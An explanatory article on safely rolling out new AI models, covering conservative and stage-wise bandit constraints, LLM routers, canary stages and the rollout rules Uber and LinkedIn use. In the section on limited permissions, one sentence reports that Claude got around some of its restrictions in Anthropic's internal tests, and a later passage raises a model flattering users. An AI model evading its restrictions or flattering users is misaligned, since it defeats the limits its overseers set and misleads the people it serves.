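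The simulation results are more encouraging. The researchers created 100 options with four features each, used the tenth-best option as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Conservative Linear UCB satisfied the constraint at every value of α they tried. Ordinary linear UCB violated it in a large share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. However, real ratings won't follow the linear formula exactly, as the simulated rewards did.

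### Why the old model's record isn't enough

A company that launches a new model usually has millions of rated answers from the old one. These shrink the ellipsoid only in the directions the old model's answers covered. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* warns that baseline data may give good estimates only in a "limited subspace". In the example, the logs establish that the old model succeeds on 80% of medical questions. The new model's rate on the same questions is a different weight, so old answers can't establish whether it is 60% or 95%, however many there are. The company can still use the logs to find which questions are hard for the old model, which is a reasonable clue to what to test first.

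Logs from a service that already runs several models contain more information, but past routing decisions distort them. If the company sent hard coding questions to a large model and easy ones to a small model, the large model may have the lower success rate in the logs even if it would do better on both. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) learns from such logs and corrects for which model got which request. Such a correction works only where each model had some chance of getting similar requests, so it can't help with a model that has never received any. A company can make its future logs much more useful by assigning a small share of requests to models at random.

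### The price of small segments

Measuring a success rate to within 1.4 percentage points takes 10,000 rated answers, by the formula given earlier. If medical questions are 10% of traffic, the service needs 100,000 ratings overall to get 10,000 medical ones, which takes 20 million requests at one rating per 200 answers. Questions about doses for children might be 0.1% of traffic, and the same precision for them would take two billion requests, or more than five years at a million a day.

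This is a reason to divide requests no more finely than the decision needs, and to collect ratings unevenly. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), the learner chooses when and where to collect feedback. If the company grades one medical answer in 20 instead of one in 200, it gets as many medical ratings as it would at the old rate if all its traffic were medical. But it would have to grade 5,000 medical answers a day, which probably means using an automated grader and having doctors check a sample.

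### Borrowing evidence from other requests

The other way to save time is to share information between segments. Suppose the coding requests cover 20 programming languages, each with 1.5% of traffic, and the new model improves on all of them by about the same amount. A single weight for "new model on code" then gets 20 times as many ratings as a weight for one language would.

The same method fails badly if the requests aren't alike. Suppose the learner assumes that the new model changes the success rate by the same amount for every kind of request. If each model gets half of the traffic, the least-squares estimate of the change is 2.8 points, so the learner predicts that the new model will succeed on 82.8% of medical questions, when its true rate is 60%. More data narrows the interval around the wrong prediction. Once the interval's lower end rises above 76%, the new model passes the budget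 check for medical questions, even if they have their own constraint.

The guarantee assumes that the linear formula is correct, but the algorithm doesn't test this. The company can test it by comparing predicted ratings with actual ones for each kind of request. An error of 23 points would show up after about 40 medical ratings, while an error of five points would take several hundred.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with sharing information between models. When one model answers a request, a separate predictor estimates how related models would have done, and the learner uses these estimates as extra data. Good estimates speed up learning, but noisy ones add a term to the regret bound. This term grows as √T, like the ordinary regret, so its share of the bound doesn't shrink with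 more traffic.

Their safer design runs one learner on real ratings only and another on the pooled data, then shifts weight toward whichever does better. Its regret is at most a constant factor worse than the better learner's. When deciding what to try, a company could combine pooled and separate estimates for its segments in the same way. For the medical constraint, it should probably use only medical ratings, because low overall regret doesn't ensure an adequate success rate on medical questions.

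### Routers trained on bandit feedback

Routers like the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 face the same learning problem as a rollout by request type, although most research on them is about saving money by sending easy requests to cheap models. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that developers typically train routers on data in which every model has answered every query. Such data are expensive to collect and to keep current as new models appear. Several recent routers instead learn from bandit feedback, which is the result from only the model chosen for each query.

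In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router on five sets of test questions, showing it only the chosen model's result for each question. On new questions from the same sets, the router averaged 73.57%, compared with 70.87% for always using the largest model. On three unfamiliar sets, it averaged 66.08%, compared with 64.50%. Across all eight sets, it cost about a seventh as much as always using the largest model.

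As in the three-segment example, those averages hide differences between kinds of request. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the router scored 43.01% and the largest model 29.15%. On the other four familiar sets, the two were within 1.3 points of each other, and the router did slightly worse on two of them, including school mathematics. On the three unfamiliar sets, the router scored 5.4 points higher on one and slightly lower on the other two. The losses are small enough to be noise, but a company whose users mostly want help with mathematics would see no improvement in quality.

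*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a company report, is less favorable to learning from bandit feedback alone. It tested routers that chose among ten models on 8,400 queries, using a score that combines accuracy and cost. Always choosing the single best model scored 70.3, and perfect choices would have scored 80.7. Four routers trained only on bandit feedback scored between 69.8 and 70.7. The version that the company submitted to a public ranking scored 72.1, and it started from offline tests in which all ten models answered the same prompts.

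The bandit-trained versions probably had too little data for the number of features they used. They learned from 5,000 prompts, so if each prompt was replayed once, they had an average of 500 ratings per model to estimate 424 feature weights. When Bao and colleagues removed the features that describe the request from a router trained on full results, it sent every request to one model. In the three-segment example, such a router would send every request to the new model.

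Their router also switched models 16.7% of the time when they paraphrased the prompts. They reduced this to 2.4% by choosing the model with the better average record in near-ties, which lowered the score by about 0.9 points. In a rollout, the natural rule for near-ties is to choose the old model, so that a patient who rewords a question doesn't get a different model and perhaps a contradictory answer.

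Other designs use different feedback or a different limit. The router in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) learns from users' choices between two answers. The router in *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (2025) starts from human preference data, then refines its choices with live feedback while staying within a spending limit.

### Trying out a newly added model

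*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) simulates the arrival of a new model. A router first learns to divide requests among three models under a spending limit. A fourth model is then added with no prior data. The router sends it 20 requests unconditionally, then uses a version of UCB to assign the rest. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and its share of requests settled at around 4% to 10%, depending on the spending limit. When it was good but expensive, tight limits kept its share down. When it was bad, the router rejected it in every run.

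This is far faster than the rollouts in the earlier table, partly because an automated judge scored every answer. If only one answer in 200 were rated, collecting the same 142 ratings would take about 28,000 requests. The router also had no quality constraint. Under the conservative constraint, with α at 0.05 and an empty budget, the old model would have to serve 380 requests before the new one could safely take 20 in a row.

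Twenty requests also provide very little information about a small segment. In the three-segment example, they would include two medical questions on average, and none at all 12% of the time. If there were exactly two, the new model would get both right 36% of the time despite its 60% success rate. A fixed quota for each kind of request would prevent the most severe undersampling. The company could fill the quota using shadow traffic, so that users would still receive the old model's answers in the meantime.

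### Does any router protect a baseline?

None of the routers described so far limits how much quality may fall below an existing model's. A few others guarantee a minimum share of satisfactory answers, usually because a service contract requires it.

*MESS+* (Woisetschläger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running count of the shortfall, called a virtual queue. If the floor is a 76% success rate, each failure adds 0.76 to the queue and each success subtracts 0.24, but the queue never goes below zero. The longer the queue, the more the router favors quality over cost. Because the queue responds only after users have received bad answers, the floor is guaranteed only on average over enough requests. The conservative budget check instead refuses a risky choice before any shortfall can occur.

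MESS+ protects users while it explores by sending the request to every model and returning the largest model's answer. But learning from the other answers requires knowing whether each would have satisfied a user who never saw it. *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees* (Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement in a later router, SLARouter, because fewer than 5% of requests may get any feedback. SLARouter explores by picking one model at random and giving its answer to the user. With the adjustable constant in its formula set to 1, the chance of a random pick is 32% at the hundredth request and 3% at the millionth. With two models, the new one would get about a fifth of the first hundred requests from exploration alone, whereas the conservative constraint would allow it 5%.

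If a user leaves no rating and there is no automated judge, SLARouter updates its queue with its own prediction of whether the answer was satisfactory. More than 95% of the record may then be predictions. If the predictor overrates the new model on medical questions, SLARouter would send it those questions, and the predictions would hide the resulting shortfall.

*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) comes closest to a baseline constraint. Its router guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the share of satisfactory answers over a fixed number of requests will reach a floor. The router has a fallback model with a known success rate above the floor, much like the old model in a rollout. It uses a queue and a safety margin on top of the floor to meet the guarantee. In simulations with an 80% floor, the complete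 method met the floor in almost every trial, while versions without the queue or without the margin almost never did.

The guarantee still differs from the conservative constraint in several ways. It applies only at the end of the horizon, not after every request. For a horizon of T rated requests, the theorem's margin is about 14.8/√T when the permitted chance of failure is 5%. In the running example, the old model is only 4 points above the floor, and the margin fits into that gap only if T is at least 137,000. The router is also designed to minimize cost, so if a cheap model is worse than the fallback, quality will fall toward the floor by design. Finally, the floor is an absolute number. If requests become harder and the old model's success rate falls to 74%, a 76% floor may be impossible to meet, whereas a limit of 95% of the baseline would fall with it.

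Anjarlekar and colleagues also compared separate and pooled learning for three simulated users who sent the same requests but had different preferences. Separate learners, each with its own queue, had lower costs, and both approaches met the floor. A queue for each user gives stronger protection than a queue for each kind of request, but few real users rate enough answers for this to work.

### When the mix of requests changes

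A decision based on the overall average can become wrong even if neither model changes. If medical questions grow from 10% of traffic to more than 21%, with writing and coding still in a ratio of two to one, the new model becomes worse overall than the old one. When medical questions reach about 37%, the new model's average falls below 76%. A learner that switched all traffic to the new model in September might therefore exceed its permitted loss in a bad flu season.

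Conservative Linear UCB's guarantee still holds when the mix of requests changes, as long as the weights stay the same. Medical questions would still go to the old model however many there were. New kinds of requests cause more trouble. Suppose tax questions arrive in spring, the features don't distinguish them from writing requests, and the new model succeeds on 65% of them. The learner will predict 86% and send them all to the new model.

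In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how well such choices carry over to unfamiliar requests. They used published results for 44 models on 393 prompts meant to elicit harmful output, in seven categories. In one experiment, they chose the safer model in each pair using some of the categories and tested it on the others. The chosen model produced harmful output on 23.0% of the new prompts, compared with 18.7% if they had chosen in hindsight. When they split the prompts at random, so that both parts contained every category, the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points.

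Routing helped little on the unfamiliar categories. A router trained on the familiar ones averaged 22.3% harmful output, compared with 23.0% for a single model chosen on the same data. For 91% of the pairs and test groups, the router sent every request to that single model. The router did worse than the best model chosen in hindsight, but no company could have made that choice in advance.

The experiment used fixed routers without a conservative constraint, so it doesn't test Conservative Linear UCB itself. It tests the assumption behind every such guarantee, that results on familiar requests predict results on new ones. This assumption often failed for harmful prompts. A company can run the same check before a rollout by leaving out one kind of request at a time, training on the rest, and seeing whether the lower bounds hold for the kind it left out. Where the bounds fail, the learner shouldn't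 use the new model's results on familiar requests to judge how it will do on unfamiliar ones. The old model should keep handling unfamiliar requests until the new model has ratings on them, even if their features make them look like ordinary writing.

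## Limits that hold for every request

A cumulative constraint lets a company offset bad answers today with good answers from last week. In the running example, with μ₀ = 0.80 and α = 0.05, a million baseline requests build up a budget of 40,000. Each failure uses 0.76 of that budget, so a new model could then fail about 52,600 times in a row before total reward fell below the required minimum. At a million requests a day, those failures would last about 76 minutes. If ratings arrived a day late, Conservative UCB would allow this, because the budget would be large enough even if every one of those requests failed.

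Starting the count at launch doesn't solve the problem, because a good new model also builds up a surplus of successes. After a million requests at 84% success, it would have 80,000 more successes than the constraint requires. If a faulty server then broke the model, the constraint would permit about 105,000 failures in a row.

A stage-wise constraint removes the carry-over by setting a limit for each request separately. If m(t) is the mean reward of whatever serves request t, the rule is

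m(t) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀ for every t

In the running example, every request must go to a version whose true success rate is at least 76%. This is still a limit on the mean, so the old model meets it even though it fails one user in five.

### Mixing a little exploration into the baseline

Much of the work on stage-wise limits assumes that the learner can vary its actions continuously, as a doctor can vary a dose. Each action is a list of features, and the linear model described earlier gives its expected reward. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, introduced a method that starts from an action known to be safe and combines it with exploratory ones. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, improved on it. Their algorithm does the following in each round:

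1. It estimates the weights and a confidence set, as Conservative Linear UCB does.
2. It lists the actions that would earn at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward under every set of weights in the confidence set.
3. If the list isn't empty and the data cover all directions well enough, it plays the action on the list that looks best under a randomly perturbed estimate.
4. Otherwise it plays (1 − ρ) parts of the baseline action and ρ parts of a random action of length 1.

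If the baseline has a constant reward r, the mixture in step 4 is always safe when ρ is at most αr/(S + r), where S is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector. With r = 0.80, α = 0.05 and S = 1, this limit is 2.2%. At that limit, even if the random part has the lowest possible reward, −1, the mixture has a reward of 0.978 × 0.80 − 0.022 = 0.76.

The regret is of order √T log^(3/2) T over T rounds, or √T log T for a version based on UCB, which is about what these methods achieve without a safety limit. The algorithm needs the cautious mixture in only about log T rounds, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's bound was of order √T. But the constants are large. With two features and the numbers above, the bound on cautious rounds is tens of millions, so it is uninformative for a rollout with a million rated requests. The method did much better in simulation. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and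 α = 0.2, its expected reward began near 0.475, rose as it learned, and stayed above the required 0.4 throughout the 3,000 rounds shown.

Later work shares learning across several problems. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), each agent in a network faces its own problem, and the agents cooperate to raise the network's total reward while respecting the limit in every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) studies tasks that each have d weights, all of which depend on the same small number r of underlying factors. The limit applies to every task in every round. The learner begins with a cautious mixture, then chooses the action that looks best. It makes no separate safety check at that point because its estimates are by then provably accurate enough for that action to satisfy the limit.

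Over N rounds of T tasks, with d features and r shared factors, the regret is of order √(rNT), compared with dT√N for solving the tasks separately. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two shared factors, as in Lin and Moothedath's simulations, that is about 700 times smaller before constants and logarithms. Sharing factors across tasks could also help a company that wants a separate limit for each kind of request. However, the proof assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a normal distribution, which Lin and Moothedath call restrictive after the first phase. Their simulated rewards also had a noise variance of 0.000001, compared with 0.16 for an answer that succeeds 80% of the time.

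### Learning where the limit lies

Sometimes the limit applies to a quantity other than the reward, and the learner doesn't know which actions exceed it. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires μᵀBx ≤ c in every round, where x is the action, the matrix B and threshold c are known, and the weights μ are unknown. The learner starts with random actions small enough to satisfy the limit for any weights up to an assumed maximum length. It then considers only actions that satisfy the limit under all weights still plausible given the data, and chooses the one with the highest plausible reward.

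The regret depends on the safety gap, which is how far the best safe action is below the limit. If the gap is positive and known to the learner, regret over T rounds is of order √T, ignoring logarithms. Otherwise the guarantee weakens to order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000 before constants. If the best safe action is exactly at the limit, a learner that keeps a margin for error can't quite reach it, so it loses a little in every round.

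*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) proves a regret bound of order √T in both cases when the learner observes the cost and already has a safe action whose cost is below the limit. How much the constraint raises the bound depends on the gap between that action's cost and the limit. If failure is the cost, the baseline fails 20% of the time and the limit is 24%, the bound is 11 times what it would be with no constraint.

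All of these limits apply to averages, so they can permit an action that sometimes has terrible outcomes. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) limits the cost that actually occurs. The action is a dose between 0 and 1, and larger doses raise both the average cost and its variability. Suppose a full dose has an average cost of 0.2 and a noise parameter of 0.5, and the limit is 0.5. A limit on the average permits the full dose, but requiring the actual cost to stay below 0.5 with 95% probability permits only a dose with 35% of the full effect. The regret is still of order d√T for d features, and in experiments the method broke the limit far less often than methods that constrain the average.

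A limit that holds for every request can't apply to success and failure, since even the old model fails 20% of the time. It suits quantities that vary in size, such as money spent or the number of files changed.

### Expanding a safe set

SafeOpt, from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, drops the weighted-sum formula and assumes that similar actions have similar rewards. The learner starts with at least one action known to be safe and a number L, the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. If a tested action x earns at least ℓ, then any action x′ is safe when

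ℓ − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

where h is the required minimum. Suppose the action is a setting on a dial from 0 to 1, the current setting succeeds at least 79% of the time, and h is 76%. If L is 0.5, every setting within 0.06 is safe to try. Testing those settings may prove others safe, and the set grows. In each round, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the actions that might be best or might enlarge the set.

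With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and gets within a chosen distance ε of the best action it can safely reach. The number of trials this takes grows with the size of the reachable set and roughly with 1/ε². This guarantee doesn't count the reward lost along the way, so it isn't a regret bound. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) later proved a regret bound for a safe variant of UCB in a similar setting, in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on movie ratings and on measurements of spinal stimulation in injured rats, where a bad electrode setting can hurt. SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and very rarely made an unsafe choice, while ordinary UCB soon crossed the safety limit.

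The word "reachable" matters. If a much better setting lies beyond a stretch of bad ones, SafeOpt will never find it.

Safety also depends on L, which somebody has to supply. If the true value in the dial example is 2, the safe distance is 0.015, and a learner using 0.5 would go four times that far. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that a worst-case value is usually so large that the safe set hardly grows. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants leave L out and rely on the statistical model's confidence intervals. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) keeps the smoothness assumption, and its safe set, like SafeOpt's, can never shrink, which is reasonable for a machine whose behavior stays the same. But the requests an AI service gets change over time, so a company that borrowed the method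 would need a way to withdraw an action it had approved.

### Nothing in between

None of these methods directly fits a choice between two model versions, because that choice has no intermediate settings. Pacchiano and colleagues require every point on the line between the safe action and any other action to be available. A service can't answer a question with 2% of a new model the way a doctor can give 2% of a dose. Engineers can average the weights of two closely related models, but the resulting model's success rate won't necessarily fall between theirs.

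Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can meet a stage-wise limit with high probability when the options are separate. Using the safe option gives the learner no information about the others, and the first use of another option may break the limit. In the running example, the new model's lowest plausible success rate before launch is 0%, so it can never serve its first request.

Offline tests could break the deadlock, but the whole decision would then depend on them. The version that scored 80% offline, with a five-point allowance for live use, could start with 63% of traffic under the cumulative constraint but would get none under the stage-wise one. More tests wouldn't help, because the allowance keeps its lower bound from rising above 75%. A version that scored 84% would pass, with a lower bound of 77.6%, and could then take every request at once. The stage-wise constraint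 therefore leaves no room for a gradual rollout when it is applied to whole models.

### What could serve as a small step

A company would probably do better to start with requests where failure does little damage, such as suggesting a title for a document, whether or not they are easy. Starting with easy requests and moving on to harder ones, as SafeOpt moves outward from its starting point, is less useful under the stage-wise rule, which compares the new model with the old one on the same request. The old model also does better on easy requests, which raises the floor, so if it succeeds on 98% of them, the new model must succeed on at least 93.1%. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful, because results on familiar harmful prompts poorly predicted results on unfamiliar ones in the experiments described earlier.

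Limited permissions resemble a dose more closely. An agent might first only read files, then draft changes, then make reversible changes, and finally spend money up to a cap. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, a dose of zero is always safe, so the learner can start there without any data. Permissions offer the same starting point, and they limit the damage from a single request even if the model behaves as badly as possible.

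The comparison fails for learning. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume a known curve for how the dose scales its effects. Dividing a measured cost by the curve's value gives an estimate for the full dose, and because the noise shrinks with the dose too, a trial at a tenth of the effect is as informative as one at full strength. Permissions have no such curve. An agent that can't make payments provides no evidence, apart from any blocked attempts, of how well it would make them. A month of reading files without errors is therefore weak support for letting an agent delete them, and each new permission needs its own tests. The limits must also hold, but Claude got around some of its restrictions in Anthropic's internal tests.

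Human review can protect users from a model that nobody has yet shown to be good. Suppose a reviewer reads each of the new model's answers before the user does and replaces the failures with answers from the old model. If the new model succeeds at rate p and the reviewer catches a share c of its failures, users get a successful answer at the rate

p + (1 − p)cμ₀

For this to reach (1 − α)μ₀ even when p is 0, c must be at least 1 − α, so the reviewer must catch 95% of failures. If offline tests and a cautious allowance put p at 58.6% or more, the reviewer needs to catch only 53%. The formula assumes that the reviewer doesn't reject good answers and that the old model does as well as usual when it replaces a rejected answer. The second assumption is optimistic, since requests that one model fails on are probably harder for the other.

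Review also takes a lot of labor. At a million requests a day, a 1% canary produces 10,000 answers. Reading them at two minutes each takes 333 hours a day, or the full working day of about 42 people. In return, the company gets a rating for each answer. Waiting for review would annoy people in a chat, so review fits best where answers are few and can wait, or where an agent needs approval only for its riskiest actions.

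### Before and after the draw

Moradipari and colleagues' cautious mixture is a single action that combines (1 − ρ) parts of the baseline with ρ parts of something new, so everyone it affects gets something close to the baseline. A canary uses similar weights, sending a share 1 − w of requests to the old model and w to the new one, but it assigns requests at random, so most people get exactly the baseline and a few get the new model in full.

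Choosing between options at random can satisfy a stage-wise limit on average. Pacchiano and colleagues relax the limit so that it applies to the expected result before the random draw. Their method for separate options sets the probability of using each one and needs no intermediate settings. If the current model succeeds on 80% of requests and a 5% canary serves a model that always fails, each request has a 76% chance of success before the draw, because 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. With a 1% canary, the chance is 79.2%.

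This relaxed rule fixes the saved-up budget problem. The limit on the new model's share follows the same formula as before but applies to each request instead of the total since launch, so old successes can no longer make traffic jump from 5% to 100%. For the new model that succeeds 84% of the time, the old model has to serve about 3,200 rated requests instead of 910. At one rating per 200 answers, the new model can take all traffic after about 26 hours instead of seven. For most services, that delay is probably acceptable.

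The rule can't protect the person who draws the new model. If that model always fails, a person whose chance of success was 76% before the draw has no chance after it. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, object that such policies are safe only in aggregate. In their example, one option earns 0.5 and never does harm, while the other earns 1 and always does harm. If the tolerated risk is 5%, the best policy under the relaxed rule uses the harmful option 5% of the time, forever. At a million requests a day, an operator following that policy would knowingly harm 50,000 people daily. Chen and colleagues argue that in a clinical trial, giving one patient an ineffective placebo doesn't make it acceptable to give another a harmful dose.

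Their alternative counts every use of an unsafe option as a loss that no reward can offset. The learner may use an option until there is enough data to conclude that it is unsafe, and the number of unsafe uses then grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. If a new model fails 30% of the time and the limit is 24%, the main term of their bound over a million rated requests is about 490 requests. This limits how many people get the unsafe model but does not protect the first of them, because a new model is presumed safe until proven otherwise.

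The effect of the random draw depends partly on whether the company assigns models by request or by user. Suppose each user sends 20 requests a day and the new model in a 5% canary always fails. If the company assigns models by request, users get an average of one answer a day from the new model, and only about one user in 400 gets five or more. If it assigns them by user, as companies generally do, one user in 20 gets only failures all day. The average before the draw is 76% in both cases.

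For a clumsy summary, protection before the draw is probably enough, since the loss is small and the user can ask again. For harms that nobody can undo, a low chance of drawing the new model doesn't protect the person who draws it. That person needs a limit on what the model can do, or somebody checking its actions. For example, an agent with a spending cap of $20 per task can't lose more than $20 on any one task. But in a 5% canary at a million tasks a day, it could still lose $1 million a day, so the company needs to limit the canary's share as well.

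## Setting the size of each rollout stage

Release engineers usually keep the new version's share of traffic fixed for hours or days, look at the results and then set the next share, whereas a bandit algorithm can adjust the share after every request. The engineers have to choose each stage's share using only the results they have when that stage starts.

### Why traffic moves in batches

Results take time to arrive. If success means that the user comes back the next day, a stage that runs on Monday has no complete results until Tuesday night. Ratings that users give immediately also accumulate slowly. At one rating per 200 answers, a 5% share of a million daily requests produces about ten ratings an hour, so there is little point in adjusting the share every minute. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024), a study of marketing experiments at Amazon, notes that most experimentation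 systems update their models daily or weekly.

Users also need to stay on one version, at least within a conversation, because each answer builds on earlier ones. Companies usually do this with a hash function, which turns a user's ID into a number that looks random but never changes. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, users numbered 0 to 4 get the new model at a 5% share, and users 5 to 19 are added at 20%. Nobody switches back and forth, but the first 5% are exposed to any fault the longest.

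This makes the data less informative than they look, since one user's answers tend to succeed or fail together. If each user contributes 20 answers with a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 answers are about as informative as 3,400 independent ones. Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring such correlation raised the false alarm rate in Uber's data above the intended 5%. They corrected for it by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out one group at a time.

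Finally, a rollout in stages gives engineers time to move servers from the old model to the new one. In an earlier example, Conservative UCB raised the new model's share from 5% to 100% in one step, which would require 20 times as many servers for that model.

### Simpson's paradox

Changing the shares between stages can make a better model look worse. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests on Saturday, when they are easy, and 1,000 on Monday, when they are hard. The new model gets 10% of traffic on Saturday and 50% on Monday:

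| | Old model, all requests | New model | Old model, equal-sized control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 810 of 900 (90%) | 92 of 100 (92%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Monday | 300 of 500 (60%) | 310 of 500 (62%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Both days | 1,110 of 1,400 (79%) | 402 of 600 (67%) | 390 of 600 (65%) |

The new model is two points better on each day but 12 points worse overall, because most of its requests came on the hard day. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) warned in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that gradual rollouts make it easy to pick the wrong winner through this effect, known as Simpson's paradox. Uber's equal groups avoid the problem because both have the same mix of days, as the last column shows.

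Fiez and colleagues describe a bandit that had this problem. It divided traffic between two marketing messages and by day eight was sending most of it to message A. Six days later, B had received too little traffic to establish which message was better. B had done better on most days. Conservative UCB has the same weakness, because it averages all of a version's results together.

Fiez and colleagues remedy this by dividing each success by the probability that the request went to that version. In the table, the new model's 92 successes at a 10% share count as 920, and its 310 at a 50% share count as 620. The total is 1,540 out of 2,000, or 77%. The same calculation gives the old model 75%, which recovers the new model's two-point advantage. However, the method adds noise, since each success in a 1% canary counts as 100. For a rollout with two versions, an equal-sized control group is simpler.

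### Uber's three rules

Zhao and colleagues propose three ways to choose the next share. All three run alongside a sequential test that can stop the rollout at any time.

The time-based rule is a schedule fixed in advance, like the five-day one described earlier. Engineers find it easy to understand, but it expands the rollout at the same pace whether the results are clear or doubtful.

The power-based rule sizes each stage to collect enough data to detect the smallest drop that matters. By Uber's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% success to 76% requires about 2,500 rated answers from each version, and a drop to 79% requires about 40,000. If the observed drop is larger than the smallest one that matters, the stage needs fewer users, because a large drop takes less data to confirm. Engineers can also set a maximum for each stage.

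The risk-based rule limits the probability of a large total loss. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the new version's effect before any data, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. The next stage can then be as large as possible while satisfying

P(N × effect ≤ −C) ≤ R

where N is the total number of users who will have had the new version by the end of that stage, C is the largest acceptable loss and R is the permitted probability of exceeding it.

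None of these rules raises the share above 50%. Above that, the control group would be smaller than the treatment group, and each further increase would make the comparison less precise. The new version goes from 50% to 100% in one step, once there are enough data to rule out the smallest drop that matters.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rules by replaying a week of data from a harmless release. In half of the tests, they added an artificial change averaging 5% to represent a fault. Each figure below comes from 200 runs:

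| Rule | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to full release without a fault | Faulty runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, slow | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed schedule, fast | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was set to exceed the limit 10% of the time and came close. The slow fixed schedule did equally well on that measure, so the risk-based rule's benefit in this test was speed. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a fixed schedule, which they consider safe enough for most business uses.

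They also suggested that reinforcement learning might eventually set the pace. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella, 2022) tested this on a record of 136 software defects. For the same delivery time, the learned schedules had on average 2.8 times the downtime of the best fixed waiting times. The comparison favored the fixed times, because the researchers chose them using the full data, but it gives a company no reason to replace a simple schedule yet.

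### LinkedIn's phases

Engineers at LinkedIn waited too long at small rollout stages. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* (for "speed, quality and risk") that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year and used more than 300 different sequences of rollout percentages in 2015 alone. The average experiment had four stages of about six days each. Teams spent almost as long at 5% as at 50%, although a 5% stage provides much less information.

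If all the remaining traffic serves as the control group, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the new version's share of traffic. The variance is lowest at a 50% share, about five times as high at 5%, and about 25 times as high at 1%. In the running example, the new model would need 50 days at a 1% share to collect the 2,500 ratings required by the power calculation, compared with one day at 50%.

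SQR therefore gives each phase its own purpose:

1. Small stages of up to 25% look for serious harm. Engineers should move on as soon as the risk appears low, without waiting for a statistically significant result.
2. A stage at 50% measures the effect. It lasts at least a week, because a single day overrepresents heavy users and because reactions to a novelty can fade.
3. If engineers are worried about server load, they add short stages such as 75%, lasting a day or less and covering the busiest hours.
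4. If there is a specific question about long-term effects, a small group, such as 5% of users, stays on the old version for a month or more.

Like LinkedIn, Optimizely recommends a day or two at small shares of traffic, followed by a stage at maximum precision. The advice appears in *Controlled traffic allocation ramping*, the documentation for its commercial testing tool.

To decide when a small stage can grow, Xu and colleagues define the risk of a share q as the size of the relative effect, times the fraction of traffic the change affects, times q. Suppose a new model lowers success by 2% on coding requests, which are 30% of traffic. At a 10% share, its risk is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.06%. If the company tolerates a risk of 0.1%, the share could rise to 16.7%. LinkedIn's stages are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, so the algorithm would pick 10%, the largest stage within that limit.

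The formula sets a minimum for each of the last two factors, so that a severe fault counts as risky even if it reaches few people. With both minimums at 10%, a model that halved success on 1% of requests would have a risk of 0.5% at a 1% share. Without them, its risk would be 0.005%.

The formula also uses the absolute size of the effect, because Xu and colleagues had seen improvements in a metric turn out to be bad. This precaution makes sense for AI models. For example, an unexpectedly large rise in thumbs-up ratings could be a reason to check whether the model is flattering users before moving to the next stage.

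LinkedIn's settings suit a company that can catch bad releases in other ways. They allow a 20% chance of approving a share that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the algorithm recommends a larger share anyway. This is reasonable for a new color scheme, but a week without enough evidence is a poor reason to expose more people to a model that gives medical advice.

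Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments and found that the algorithm would have roughly halved the time needed to reach 50%. At a 5% share, it would have approved an increase for 58% of them after one day, and in every case a full week of data led to the same decision. But because they simulated the small stages with data from the 50% stage, the replay couldn't reveal cases where a version behaves differently at different shares.

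### Limiting the risk of ruin

SQR evaluates each increase separately, so a rollout with many stages can take a small risk many times. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead sets one loss limit for the entire rollout. The risk of ruin is the probability of exceeding that limit.

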